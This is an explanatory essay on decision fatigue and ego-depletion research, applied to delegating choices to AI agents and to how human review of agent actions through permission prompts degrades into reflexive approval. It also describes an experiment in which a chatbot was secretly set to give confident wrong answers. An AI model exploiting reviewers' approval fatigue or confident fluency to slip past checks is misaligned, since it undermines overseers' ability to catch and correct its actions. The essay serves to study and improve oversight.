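# Decision Fatigue and the Case for Delegating Everyday Decisions to AI: What the Psychology Supports

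## The argument from tired users to delegated decisions

Decision fatigue is the claimed decline in the quality or effort of a person's decisions after many earlier decisions. The idea grew out of laboratory research on self-control in the 1990s. Doctors now warn patients about it, and software companies advertise products against it. It is also used to argue for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks in several steps and act on their own along the way. An agent might sort an inbox, book a table, or write and run code. People often hear that they should hand small decisions to agents because deciding wears them out. Organisations that deploy agents hear that, for the same reason, users will not keep checking what an agent does. Large replications of the experiments behind this reasoning disagree, so whether it is sound remains an open question.

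### The argument and its two conclusions

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Each decision draws on a limited mental capacity and leaves less of it for the next.
2. An ordinary day holds enough decisions to run that capacity down.
3. A person who hands over the small decisions keeps more of the capacity for the large ones.
4. Reviewing an AI system's actions means making decisions too, so it runs down the same capacity, and users will stop reviewing carefully.

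This argument leads to two conclusions. The first is that delegating small decisions to AI benefits people because they will then make better decisions on important matters. The second is a prediction that people who have to review an AI system's actions will gradually stop doing so, and that designers should therefore build systems that need little checking.

The claimed benefit of delegation depends heavily on the idea that decisions draw on a shared capacity that runs out. If choosing lunch does not impair the choice of a mortgage, a person who lets software choose lunch saves a few minutes and perhaps feels some relief, but does not choose a better mortgage. Even if the capacity exists, delegating lunch helps with the mortgage only if choosing lunch would use a noticeable amount of it and a break or a night's sleep would not restore it in time.

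The prediction that users will stop checking an agent's requests could hold even if deciding does not exhaust people. Users might approve requests without checking because they are tired, but also because they are bored, because the last two hundred requests were harmless, or because they have sensibly come to trust the agent. Evidence that users stop checking therefore does not show that deciding exhausts people, and a failed experiment on exhaustion gives no reason to expect users to check carefully. Even if reviewers are tired, that alone does not justify the advice to build systems that need little checking, because an organisation could try to help the reviewers instead.

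### The benefit claim in advertising and medical advice

Ohai.ai sells an AI assistant for households, and its blog makes nearly the full argument for the benefit of delegating decisions. *How Can Decision Fatigue Affect Your Day-to-Day?*, by Team Ohai, says that "every choice takes a bit of your mental energy" and that choices get worse as this energy fades over the day. Its remedy is to "save your focus for the important stuff" and let the assistant set reminders, manage email and plan meals. The article mentions that psychologists have studied judges, doctors and pilots but names no study. Saner.AI, which sells a planning assistant, makes a shorter version of the argument in *AI Assistant for Work*, a 2026 ranking of such products that includes its own. The company says its planner sorts the day's tasks by urgency, context and workload, "reducing decision fatigue".

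Medical organisations give similar advice, but they suggest delegating to other people. In an interview for the American Medical Association's *What doctors want patients to know about decision fatigue* (Berg, 2025), Lisa MacLean, a psychiatrist at Henry Ford Health in Detroit, tells patients to "stop micromanaging and let others in your life make some decisions". For example, co-workers can pick the lunch spot, children the playlist and friends the restaurant. MacLean also recommends automatic bill payment and satellite navigation, which each do one narrow job, but does not mention AI assistants. Cleveland Clinic's *8 Signs of Decision Fatigue and How To Cope* likewise suggests letting the assistant coach decide the starting lineup and the future spouse choose the caterer.

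This advice does not fully transfer to AI. MacLean's second reason for delegating is that it shows other people they are trusted, which does not apply to software. The risks also differ. A friend's choice of restaurant does not need checking because the worst outcome is a bad dinner. An agent with access to a bank account or a company's files can do more damage, so someone has to decide who checks its work.

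The sources also differ widely on how many decisions a day contains. MacLean says the average person makes over 35,000, without giving a source. Spread over sixteen waking hours, that is one decision every 1.6 seconds. Cleveland Clinic says "hundreds — maybe even thousands". The size of the gap suggests that they are counting different things. Even a reliable count would not show that an ordinary day runs the capacity down without an estimate of how much of it a typical decision uses, and neither source gives one. Cleveland Clinic cites the psychotherapist Natacha Duke as saying that decision fatigue usually lifts after a day or so.

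### The prediction in AI safety and product design

The prediction concerns human oversight, which means a person monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use a similar definition in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and note that the European Union's AI Act relies on such oversight as a main way of reducing risk. Under the Act, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, reverse or disregard a system's output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. With agents, ordinary users do much of this work by answering permission prompts, messages in which the agent asks for approval before taking an action.

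In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) predict that "decision fatigue erodes scrutiny through repeated approval requests, until review becomes reflexive." They list decision fatigue beside automation bias and the gradual loss of reviewers' skills, and describe these mechanisms as well studied. They recommend, in part, letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and leaving the rest to people.

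Anthropic has already made a product decision in line with the prediction. In August 2026, it stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to approve actions one by one. By default, a classifier (a separate automated check) now judges each action and blocks those it finds dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It explains that manual review can become "habitual" and that the prompts put too heavy a burden on developers, but it does not mention a capacity running low. Anthropic therefore reached the design conclusion without the premise about exhaustion. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since the announcement promotes longer unattended runs and higher output as benefits of the change.

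Mitchell and colleagues accept the prediction but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They describe "approval fatigue", the common name for users approving prompts with less and less scrutiny. They also argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise automation lose practice at the task and lose track of what the system is doing. They propose redesigning agents and workplaces to support the people who check, with breaks, rotation between tasks and interfaces that prompt users to think. They disagree with Anthropic about what to do once users stop checking. A finding about tiredness could not settle that disagreement alone, because the answer also depends on whether the supports work and whether the automated check misses less than a supported person does. Nor does the term "approval fatigue" settle it, since it describes a behaviour without establishing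 that tiredness is the cause.

The two conclusions are in tension because approving an action is itself a decision, a point neither vendors nor doctors bring up. In *The Exhaustion of Making Decisions* (2026), Gert Lõhmus, who develops software with several AI agents running in parallel, reports "making more decisions than ever before" and ending some evenings more exhausted than after a full day of writing code. Lõhmus writes that the agents finish within minutes and each comes back with a new context to understand and a new choice to make. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates why delegation saves effort only if reviewing the result takes less effort than making the decision, or if nobody reviews it. Skipping the review is harmless when the stakes are low, but when they are high it saves effort by giving up oversight.

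### Ego depletion, decision fatigue and mental fatigue

Public advice tends to mix up three ideas that researchers name separately. Team Ohai, for instance, call decision fatigue "a special kind of mental fatigue" and say it happens because a store of energy drains. Evidence for one of these ideas is not necessarily evidence for another.

Ego depletion is the claimed effect that using self-control on one task weakens self-control on the next. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues named it in *Ego depletion* (1998), where they proposed that choosing and self-control may draw on "a common inner resource". The paper has nearly 4,000 citations in Scopus. A typical experiment gives one group a short task that demands restraint and another group an easy version, then compares the groups on a second, unrelated task. The procedure may take less than an hour.

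Decision fatigue requires more than feeling tired. What people decide, or how carefully they decide it, has to change, usually over a working day or shift. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, a study of Swedish telephone nurses, states that the concept presupposes that fatigue shows up in behaviour. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. A 2025 review, *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices*, treats it as a "context-specific aspect of ego depletion", which includes a cause in the definition. It is better to leave the cause out, because decisions could get worse over a shift without any inner resource running low. The review also gives "choice overload" as another name for decision fatigue, but that term more often means the difficulty of choosing once among too many options, such as thirty jams on a shelf, which a person can face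 on the first decision of the morning.

Mental fatigue is tiredness and unwillingness to continue after long, demanding mental work. Researchers usually study it over periods of half an hour to many hours, often by asking people how tired they feel. The work need not involve choices or temptation. A proofreader who has spent six hours looking for misprints may be very mentally tired despite having made almost no decisions. There is no serious doubt that people get tired in this way, but researchers disagree about whether a few minutes of self-control or a series of small choices has a comparable effect, and whether tired people then make worse decisions.

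### How to read the numbers

Studies in this field usually report their results as an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores) within the groups. If scores on a concentration test have a standard deviation of 15 points and a tired group averages 4.5 points less than a rested one, d is 4.5 / 15 = 0.30.

The effect size d is more concrete when expressed as the chance that a random person from the tired group does worse than a random person from the other group. With no effect, that chance is 50%. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the gap between two such people averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, both in units of the within-group standard deviation. The chance is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Estimates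 of d for ego depletion have ranged from about 0.6 down to almost zero, and the table converts three values from that range into this chance.

| d | Gap on the 15-point scale | Chance that a random tired person does worse than a random rested person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.9 points | 52% | about 4,400 |
| 0.30 | 4.5 points | 58% | about 175 |
| 0.62 | 9.3 points | 67% | about 40 |

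The last column gives the group size at which a study has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Small studies can detect only large effects, which makes their published results especially vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.06 and journals printed only significant results, every printed study in the expected direction would overstate the effect at least tenfold. Averaging those studies would not remove the overstatement.

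Preregistration is one defence against selective reporting. Researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they see the data, so they cannot try several analyses and report only the one that worked. A team that measures five unrelated outcomes has about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even when there is no real effect. In a multi-laboratory test, many laboratories follow one plan, fixed in advance, and pool their results, which also gives them enough participants to detect small effects. Neither safeguard guarantees a good plan. If the task meant to tire participants does not, even a carefully run preregistered study will find no effect, and defenders of ego depletion can reasonably ask whether the task was hard enough.

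A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. A Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another, helps distinguish these possibilities. Someone who starts out thinking "no effect" and "some effect" are equally likely, and then sees a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of no effect, should be 80% confident that there is none.

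The figure depends on what "some effect" means. If an experiment with 200 people in each group finds a d of 0.10, that result is about 4.5 times as probable with no effect as with a true d of 0.30. But it is about 1.6 times as probable with a true d of 0.10 as with no effect. The same data count against a moderate effect and slightly in favour of a small one, so a Bayes factor means little without knowing what effect size the analysts were testing for.

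## First view: choosing uses up a limited resource

The argument for delegating small decisions rests on the limited-resource view, which holds that self-control and choosing draw on the same resource, which runs low with use. Roy Baumeister, the social psychologist most associated with this view, arrived at it by reading other people's research on self-control. As Baumeister recalls in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, people in those studies could not control their attention or impulses indefinitely. Navy personnel watching sonar screens for enemy submarines lost focus even though missing a signal could get them killed. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both and became irritable with the people they lived with. Baumeister guessed that all these efforts used the same limited energy.

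The dieting example supports the guess better than the sonar example does. A sailor may miss a signal because it is hard to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. But people lose control of their eating, smoking and temper together, and these have little in common except the need for restraint. Muraven and Baumeister (2000), in *Self-regulation and depletion of limited resources*, nevertheless treated failing vigilance as the same kind of decline. On their account, a dieter who gives in and a reviewer who stops reading an AI agent's requests have both run low on the same resource.

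### Radishes, cookies and speeches

Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice tested this idea by giving people two unrelated tasks in a row. If both tasks use the same limited resource, people should do worse on the second task after doing the first. If self-control is more like a program that a person has to switch on, they should do better, because the program is already running.

In the best known of their 1998 experiments, 67 students who had skipped a meal were split into three groups. One group sat in front of fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes but could eat only the radishes. Another could eat the cookies, and the third was given no food. Everyone then worked on geometric puzzles that had no solution. The researchers timed how long each student kept trying because, as they later explained in The Psychologist, carrying on after repeated failure takes self-discipline. The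 radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, the cookie group after about 19 and the group without food after about 21. The cookie group lasted no longer than the group without food, so eating chocolate does not explain the gap, though having to resist it might.

Another of the 1998 experiments tested the effect of choice. Researchers asked students to make a speech in favour of a large rise in tuition fees. Those told the decision was theirs gave up on the puzzles after about 14 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for those given no choice. Students who freely agreed to argue against the rise also gave up after about 14 minutes, so the strain of arguing against their own opinion probably doesn't explain the difference. Each group had only about ten people, so the result is weak evidence that choosing itself is tiring.

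### Experiments in which choosing was the tiring task

Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues (2008) developed this hint into a research programme in *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control*. The paper connects ego depletion to decision fatigue because its participants first had only to make choices, without having to resist anything. The researchers defined a choice as a conscious weighing of alternatives, which excludes habits and routines. They proposed that committing to an option takes energy beyond that needed to think about it.

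The table shows their main laboratory comparisons. The values of d come from the published means and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

| Choosing group | Comparison group | People | Later task | After choosing | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made 292 choices among products and occupations | Rated the products and occupations | 30 | Ounces of a vinegar drink swallowed | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
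| Made the same choices | Wrote opinions of eight advertisements | 30 | Ounces of a vinegar drink swallowed | 1.9 | 6.9 | 1.01 |
| Made similar product choices | Wrote opinions of eight advertisements | 25 | Seconds with an arm in ice water | 28 | 67 | 0.96 |
| Chose courses for their degree | Read about the courses | 24 | Minutes of maths practice, out of 15 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 1.06 |
| Made 35 choices about how a class would run | Read the same material | 40 | Minutes on unsolvable puzzles | 9.1 | 12.3 | 0.85 |
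| Made choices about the class for 12 minutes | Read the same material for 12 minutes | 40 | Minutes of multiplication practice | 14.7 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Configured a computer on Dell's website | Considered the options without choosing | 64, in three groups | Seconds spent on anagrams | 379 | 514 | 0.65 |

The strength of this evidence is its variety. Choosing preceded weaker performance whether the options were candles or university courses, and whether the later task involved pain, boredom or arithmetic. The researchers also addressed several other possible explanations. After noticing that choosing took longer than rating, they gave the comparison group a task of equal length. In the ice-water experiment, the person timing participants did not know who had been choosing. Mood did not differ between the groups in the experiments that measured it.

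The results were mixed, though. Students who had chosen their courses practised maths for less time but solved as many problems as the others. Partly for this reason, the researchers ran the multiplication experiment, the only one in which choosers also made more errors per problem.

The Dell experiment matters most for AI because it separated the parts of a decision. One group chose the components of a computer, another studied the same options and formed preferences without selecting any, and a third clicked on options that someone else had picked. The third group worked on the anagrams longest, at 571 seconds, though not reliably longer than the group that only considered the options. Vohs and colleagues concluded that choosing uses up more of the limited resource than deliberating or carrying out another person's choice.

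The evidence for the difference between choosing and deliberating is weak. The researchers tested 52 people, found that an analysis requested by the paper's reviewers was inconclusive, and then tested 12 more. The final test statistic was 2.01, just above the significance threshold of about 2.00. Adding participants after seeing an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely.

In another experiment, 100 students spent 4 minutes, 12 minutes or no time choosing items for a wedding gift list. The researchers then played them a video that showed mostly static and timed how long they waited before telling anyone. Those who had chosen for 12 minutes waited longer than those who had made no choices. After 4 minutes, the effect depended on whether students had expected to enjoy the task. The researchers took this to mean that a few pleasant choices are not very tiring, but that many choices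 are tiring even when they are fun. However, the students who made no choices had only thought about their route home, so the difference could be due to mental work in general rather than choosing.

The researchers also studied 58 shoppers at an open-air mall in Salt Lake City. The shoppers described the choices they had made that day, then added three-digit numbers for as long as they were willing. Those who reported making more choices, and making them more carefully, solved fewer sums, even after the researchers accounted for time spent shopping and tiredness. This is evidence of a link outside the laboratory, but it does not show that choosing caused the difference, because people who choose more carefully may also dislike arithmetic.

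How tired the shoppers felt did not predict their performance. In a pilot study of 34 students, those who made choices also reported no more fatigue than those who rated products. If this view is right, a person can be depleted without noticing, so asking users whether they feel too tired to review an agent's work would be a poor safeguard.

The weakness of the whole series is its small samples. With groups of 12 to 20 people, any statistically significant result would have a large effect size (d), whether the true effect was large or small.

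### What researchers believed in 2010

*Ego Depletion and the Strength Model of Self-Control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, combined 198 comparisons into one estimate and found an average effect size (d) of about 0.62. At the time, this seemed to show that ego depletion was real and large enough to matter. But most of the comparisons involved self-control rather than choosing, so the result supported ego depletion in general more than decision fatigue in particular.

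Carter and McCullough soon reanalysed the same data with methods meant to correct for unpublished null results, and argued that the true effect might be zero. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, found that implausible. They replied that if the findings were due to chance, about as many studies should show people doing better after exerting self-control, and journals would have been eager to publish such surprising results. This is a good argument against chance but a weaker one against selective reporting, because a researcher who expects depletion and finds the reverse may conclude that the experiment went wrong and never submit the result. Baumeister still defends the effect, and blames most failed replications on first tasks that did not deplete anyone.

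### From an empty store to a guarded one

The early version of the theory held that self-control fails when the energy for it runs out. Research on incentives made that version untenable. Muraven and Slessareva (2003), in *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure*, asked 43 students either to memorise words or to write down their thoughts while trying not to think of a white bear, which takes more restraint. All of them then tried unsolvable puzzles, some after being told that the research might help patients with Alzheimer's disease. Among students who had suppressed their thoughts, those who weren't told this persisted only about two-thirds as long as those who were. The students who were told persisted as long as those who had memorised words. Learning that a task matters cannot restore energy that has run out, so these students must have had some left.

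Supporters of this view responded that people begin to conserve the resource long before it runs out. This led to a new prediction that a depleted person who expects more demands should hold back now. Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley (2006), in *Conserving Self-Control Strength*, tested it by telling some of 93 students that they would later have to watch a very funny comedian without laughing. Among students who had already suppressed thoughts of a white bear, those who expected to have to hold back laughter kept a hand in ice water for 59 seconds, compared with 102 seconds for those who expected only to watch the comedian.

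A second experiment by Muraven and colleagues comes closer to checking an AI system. First, 103 students typed a paragraph, some normally and some leaving out every "e" and every space. They then spent about 12 minutes watching numbers flash past and pressing a key whenever a 4 followed a 6. Among students who had left out letters and spaces, those who expected another test of self-control caught about 20 targets, while those who expected hard maths or nothing in particular caught about 25. Students who had typed normally caught about 28 regardless of what they expected.

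Baumeister and Vohs drew on exercise research to explain why people would guard a resource they still have. Muscles feel tired well before they are unable to work, and one theory is that a "central governor" produces this feeling to limit exertion. Baumeister and Vohs adopted the proposal that something similar limits self-control. This governor cannot measure the remaining fuel, so it "counts the ashes", their metaphor for responding to signs that the body has been burning fuel.

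They thought the fuel was glucose, the sugar that blood carries to the body's organs. In 2007, Baumeister and colleagues reported that blood glucose fell after people exerted self-control, that low glucose was associated with poor self-control, and that a sugary drink restored performance while an artificially sweetened one did not. By 2016, Baumeister and Vohs thought the reported fall was probably a mistake. Their own laboratories had failed to replicate it, and glucose sometimes rose. They also accepted that the body keeps ample reserves even after severe exertion, and called the idea that the brain runs out of fuel "no longer tenable".

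They stood by the other two findings, but these support the theory less than they once seemed to. Much of the evidence on low glucose comes from people with diabetes and from young offenders, who differ from other people in many ways. And if well-fed students have plenty of glucose, a sugary drink is unlikely to work by correcting a shortage. Baumeister and Vohs suggest that the drink instead signals that more glucose is coming, so the body uses what it has more freely.

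If the resource isn't glucose, researchers have no direct measure of it. They infer it from the performance it is supposed to explain, and the conservation version of the theory can explain both good performance (the person dipped into reserves) and bad (the person saved them). The best defence is to test whether effort now makes later performance worse, as it should if a store exists. Baumeister and Vohs cite an experiment in which putting people in a position of leadership removed the depletion effect, but the same people then did much worse on a surprise extra test. Muraven and colleagues also found that people who held back on one task did better on the next. A later study using physical exercise found that people held back, but not that they did better afterwards, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

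### What the view predicts for a person with an AI assistant

On this view, the decisions worth delegating are those that require conscious weighing, however small. In Pacific Standard's article *Being a Decider Takes Its Toll*, Vohs said that even choosing between white and black socks "taxes the self", and suggested letting a partner plan the weekend. Delegating habits, such as the usual breakfast, would gain nothing, and delegating a few choices that a person enjoys would gain little. An article in Scientific American concluded that people should avoid making a major decision after many minor ones, so an assistant would help most in the hours before a major decision.

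The assistant would also have to do the choosing. If it offers three hotels and asks the user to pick, the user still has to compare them and commit to one. A user who simply accepts a hotel the assistant has booked is in the same position as the participants who clicked on computer parts that someone else had chosen. Carefully reviewing the assistant's choice falls somewhere between the two, and no one in the 2008 experiments did anything quite like it.

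On this view, people should become worse at reviewing an agent's work after many effortful decisions of any kind, including ones unrelated to the agent. A manager who spends the morning on hiring decisions should miss more of an agent's mistakes at noon than a colleague who spent it on routine work. Tired reviewers should also tend towards whichever response takes the least initiative. Baumeister and Vohs cite a study in which people configuring a car or ordering a tailored suit accepted the standard option more often as they made more decisions. If approval is the easy response to a permission prompt, depleted users should approve more requests, but if unanswered requests expire, they should let more of them lapse.

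If choosing uses up a limited resource, users should check better when they know an action matters and worse when they expect a demanding afternoon. Approvals given by reflex should not deplete anyone, because they involve no weighing of alternatives, so the prompts can no longer tire a user who has started clicking without reading.

Rest should restore careful checking. In one experiment that Baumeister and Vohs describe, people stood on one leg while counting down from 2,000 in sevens, and a ten-minute break restored their grip endurance to the level of people who had done an easier version. But that task was short, and Baumeister and Vohs knew of no method that had overcome severe depletion, so ten minutes may not be enough for a reviewer at the end of a long shift. A bonus or a reminder of the stakes might raise the catch rate (the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops)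 for a while, but without rest the extra effort should leave the reviewer worse at whatever comes next.

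## Second view: tired people can still think hard but are less willing to

The effort-cost view holds that tired people can still think hard but are less willing to, because the effort doesn't feel worth it. Supporters of the limited-resource view moved towards this position when they accepted that depleted people still have some of the resource left and are saving it. The effort-cost view doesn't assume a limited resource at all. On this account, a user stops reading an agent's requests because reading them no longer seems worth the effort.

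### How the view developed

In *What Is Ego Depletion?* (2012), an early version of this view, the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed that exerting self-control changes what people want and what they notice. After restraining themselves for a while, people choose to stop, and their attention shifts towards signs of reward, according to Medical Xpress' *Self-control may not be a limited resource after all* (2012). This shift in attention could matter as much as the loss of motivation when someone reviews an agent's work, because a user eager to see a task finished might not notice a warning on the screen.

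Inzlicht and Schmeichel's later handbook chapter, *Beyond limited resources*, collects findings that are hard to explain if self-control draws on a limited store. In one experiment, people did better on the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour a word is printed in while ignoring its meaning, when they were also resisting potato chips. Two simultaneous demands on one store should have made them do worse. In another, people who wrongly believed they were depleted showed poor self-control, while people who believed they had plenty of energy did well even after hard work.

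These findings come from the same kind of short laboratory tasks as the findings they challenge. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht now dismisses most of that work as unreliable. He interprets a 2025 replication with a longer first task as evidence of ordinary fatigue, which leaves people able to exert themselves but less willing to.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, proposed an explanation for why people become less willing to think hard. The mental systems that handle demanding work can do only a few things at once, so using them for one task means giving up another. Kurzban and colleagues argue that the feeling of effort is how people experience this opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. That alternative may just be daydreaming, which is pleasant and always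 available. According to *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity under simulated workday conditions, the model predicts that a long task with a fixed reward becomes steadily less worthwhile, until people withdraw their effort.

This version implies that how much a user gives up by checking depends on what else they could be doing. A developer with four other agents waiting gives up more by reading a request than someone with an empty afternoon would by reading the same one, even if both are equally rested.

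Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, added a calculation of how hard to try. "Control" here means the mental effort of keeping to a goal despite habits and distractions. Its expected value is:

expected value of control = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome) − cost of the effort

Trying harder makes good outcomes more likely but is also more taxing. Shenhav and colleagues propose that people choose the level of effort at which the expected benefits most outweigh the burden. A larger reward for correct answers raises that level. Applied to oversight, the model implies that reviewers vary how carefully they check. If checking becomes slightly less worthwhile, a reviewer may start to skim long before approving anything unread, and the change would not appear in a log of approvals.

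### When a check is worth the effort

For a single permission prompt, the calculation reduces to a short formula. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. A user who approves without reading expects to lose p × L. A user who checks pays c, the cost of checking, but catches a harmful action with probability q, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is worthwhile when the reduction is larger than the cost:

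p × q × L > c

Suppose a harmful action would take the user two hours to repair, and a check would catch 80% of harmful actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, each check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 7,200 seconds of repair work, or about 6 seconds. If 1 in 100 is harmful, it saves about 58 seconds. A 20-second check therefore saves time overall only if more than about 1 action in 290 is harmful.

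Even a fully rested user can therefore have good reason to approve requests without reading them. Tiredness raises c in the formula. If it makes 20 seconds of reading feel like 40, the break-even risk rises from about 1 in 290 to about 1 in 145. The tired user still checks actions riskier than 1 in 145, and a rested user would also skip those safer than 1 in 290, so tiredness changes what the user does only when the risk is between the two.

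The user has to estimate these quantities and may get them wrong. Two hundred harmless requests in a row are weaker evidence that an agent is safe than they seem, because if 1 request in 100 were harmful, a run that long would still happen about 13% of the time. Users can also misjudge q. Someone who doesn't understand the commands an agent proposes will catch little by reading them, however long they take.

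Even when the user's estimates are right, approving without reading may be bad for other people, because the user's L includes only the losses the user cares about. The table compares the two-hour loss with a case where the same action also harms customers, for a total loss of 200 hours.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of a check to the user (2 hours at stake) | Value of a check to everyone (200 hours at stake) |
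|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 seconds | 9.6 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 58 seconds | 96 minutes |

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the user has reason to spend only 6 seconds on a check, though the risk would justify almost 10 minutes once everyone's losses are counted. Rest would not close this gap. The organisation would have to make the user answerable for the wider loss or give the job to someone who already is.

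### Evidence that effort is unpleasant and that rewards can offset it

The effort-cost view depends on mental effort being unpleasant. David, Vassena and Bijleveld tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 358 tasks, with data from 4,670 people in 170 samples. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just finished. Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* reports that each extra point of effort was associated with 0.85 extra points of frustration. The association held regardless of education, work experience or task length, though it was weaker in studies from Asia.

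Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, accept the figure but not the conclusion that thinking is unpleasant in itself. They argue that the effort question measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. They also doubt that the studies covered thinking people had chosen to do, such as working on a puzzle for fun. The second criticism matters less for predictions about oversight, since few people choose to review permission prompts for enjoyment. A more serious limitation is that David and colleagues left out ratings of whole working days. Their result supports the claim that mental effort is unpleasant, but doesn't show that it becomes more unpleasant as people tire.

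*Mental effort and discomfort*, a 2018 experiment with a demanding memory task, comes closer to showing this. As the task went on, people tended to report less effort and more discomfort. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether they would be willing to do it again. If the same is true of reviewing, c depends more on how unpleasant checking feels than on how hard it is.

People should also try harder when the effort brings them more. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) varied both the reward for a demanding task and how much trying harder improved the chance of getting it. People performed best when both were high. The two factors roughly correspond to L and q, so raising the stakes may achieve little if reviewers believe they wouldn't spot a problem however hard they tried.

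The kind of incentive matters too. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) describes earlier research in which rewards for good performance made people faster, while penalties for poor performance made them slower and more accurate. A bonus for every request reviewed might therefore lead people to approve requests quickly, while a penalty for missing a harmful one should make them more careful.

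### Accepting wrong answers from an AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

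Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o as much as they liked before answering. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short, confident explanation. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they accepted that answer 79.8% of the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for participants without AI.

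The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants. The third gave some participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Condition | People | Correct without AI | Accepted the AI's wrong answer after consulting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 359, of whom 238 had AI | 46% | 80% |
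| Experiment 2, no time limit | 257 | 47% | 75% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 228 | 33% | 72% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 212 | 42% | 80% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 238 | 64% | 58% |

Payment and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Acceptance of its correct answers also rose slightly, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so people had not come to distrust the chatbot in general. They still accepted most of the wrong answers.

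These results fit the effort-cost view in one respect. Seven puzzles are too few to exhaust anyone, so people can accept wrong answers from an AI without being tired. Payment and feedback also raised scores without AI from 42% to 64%, so many participants who received neither could probably have solved more puzzles than they did. But Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately. Payment gives people a reason to try harder, while feedback shows them how often the chatbot is wrong, so scores could have improved because people were more willing to think, better informed, or both.

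Time pressure fits less well. It makes thinking more demanding, so people should have accepted more wrong answers, but the acceptance rate hardly changed. In a pooled analysis of the experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one, and more likely to reject it and then make a mistake of their own. The 30-second limit seems to have made checking less effective, which corresponds to a lower q in the formula.

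The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people working alone, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure, because it compares people who had access to a faulty chatbot with people who had no chatbot.

Shaw and Nave themselves argue that people surrender because fluent, confident answers seem authoritative, so they never feel the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. They reject the idea that surrender is "mere effort saving". In support of this, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who had knowingly skipped a check to save effort should have been less confident.

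Other results are compatible with either explanation. People who trusted AI more accepted more wrong answers, which makes sense if they thought errors were unlikely (a low p). Those who enjoy thinking accepted fewer, which could mean that they mind the effort of checking less. The experiments therefore show that people accept wrong answers too readily, but not how much of this is due to reluctance to make an effort.

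The puzzles also differ from permission prompts. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than people would tolerate in a working agent, and its wrong answers harmed nobody. Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that the research shows AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles cannot establish that.

### Can a flexible cost explain anything?

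Critics of cost-based explanations can object that they fit every possible result. If a reviewer checks carefully, the check must have been worth the effort, and if the reviewer just clicks "approve", it must not have been. The objection is more serious because researchers disagree about what the cost consists of. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019), a review, lists energy, missed opportunities and limits on how much the brain can process at once.

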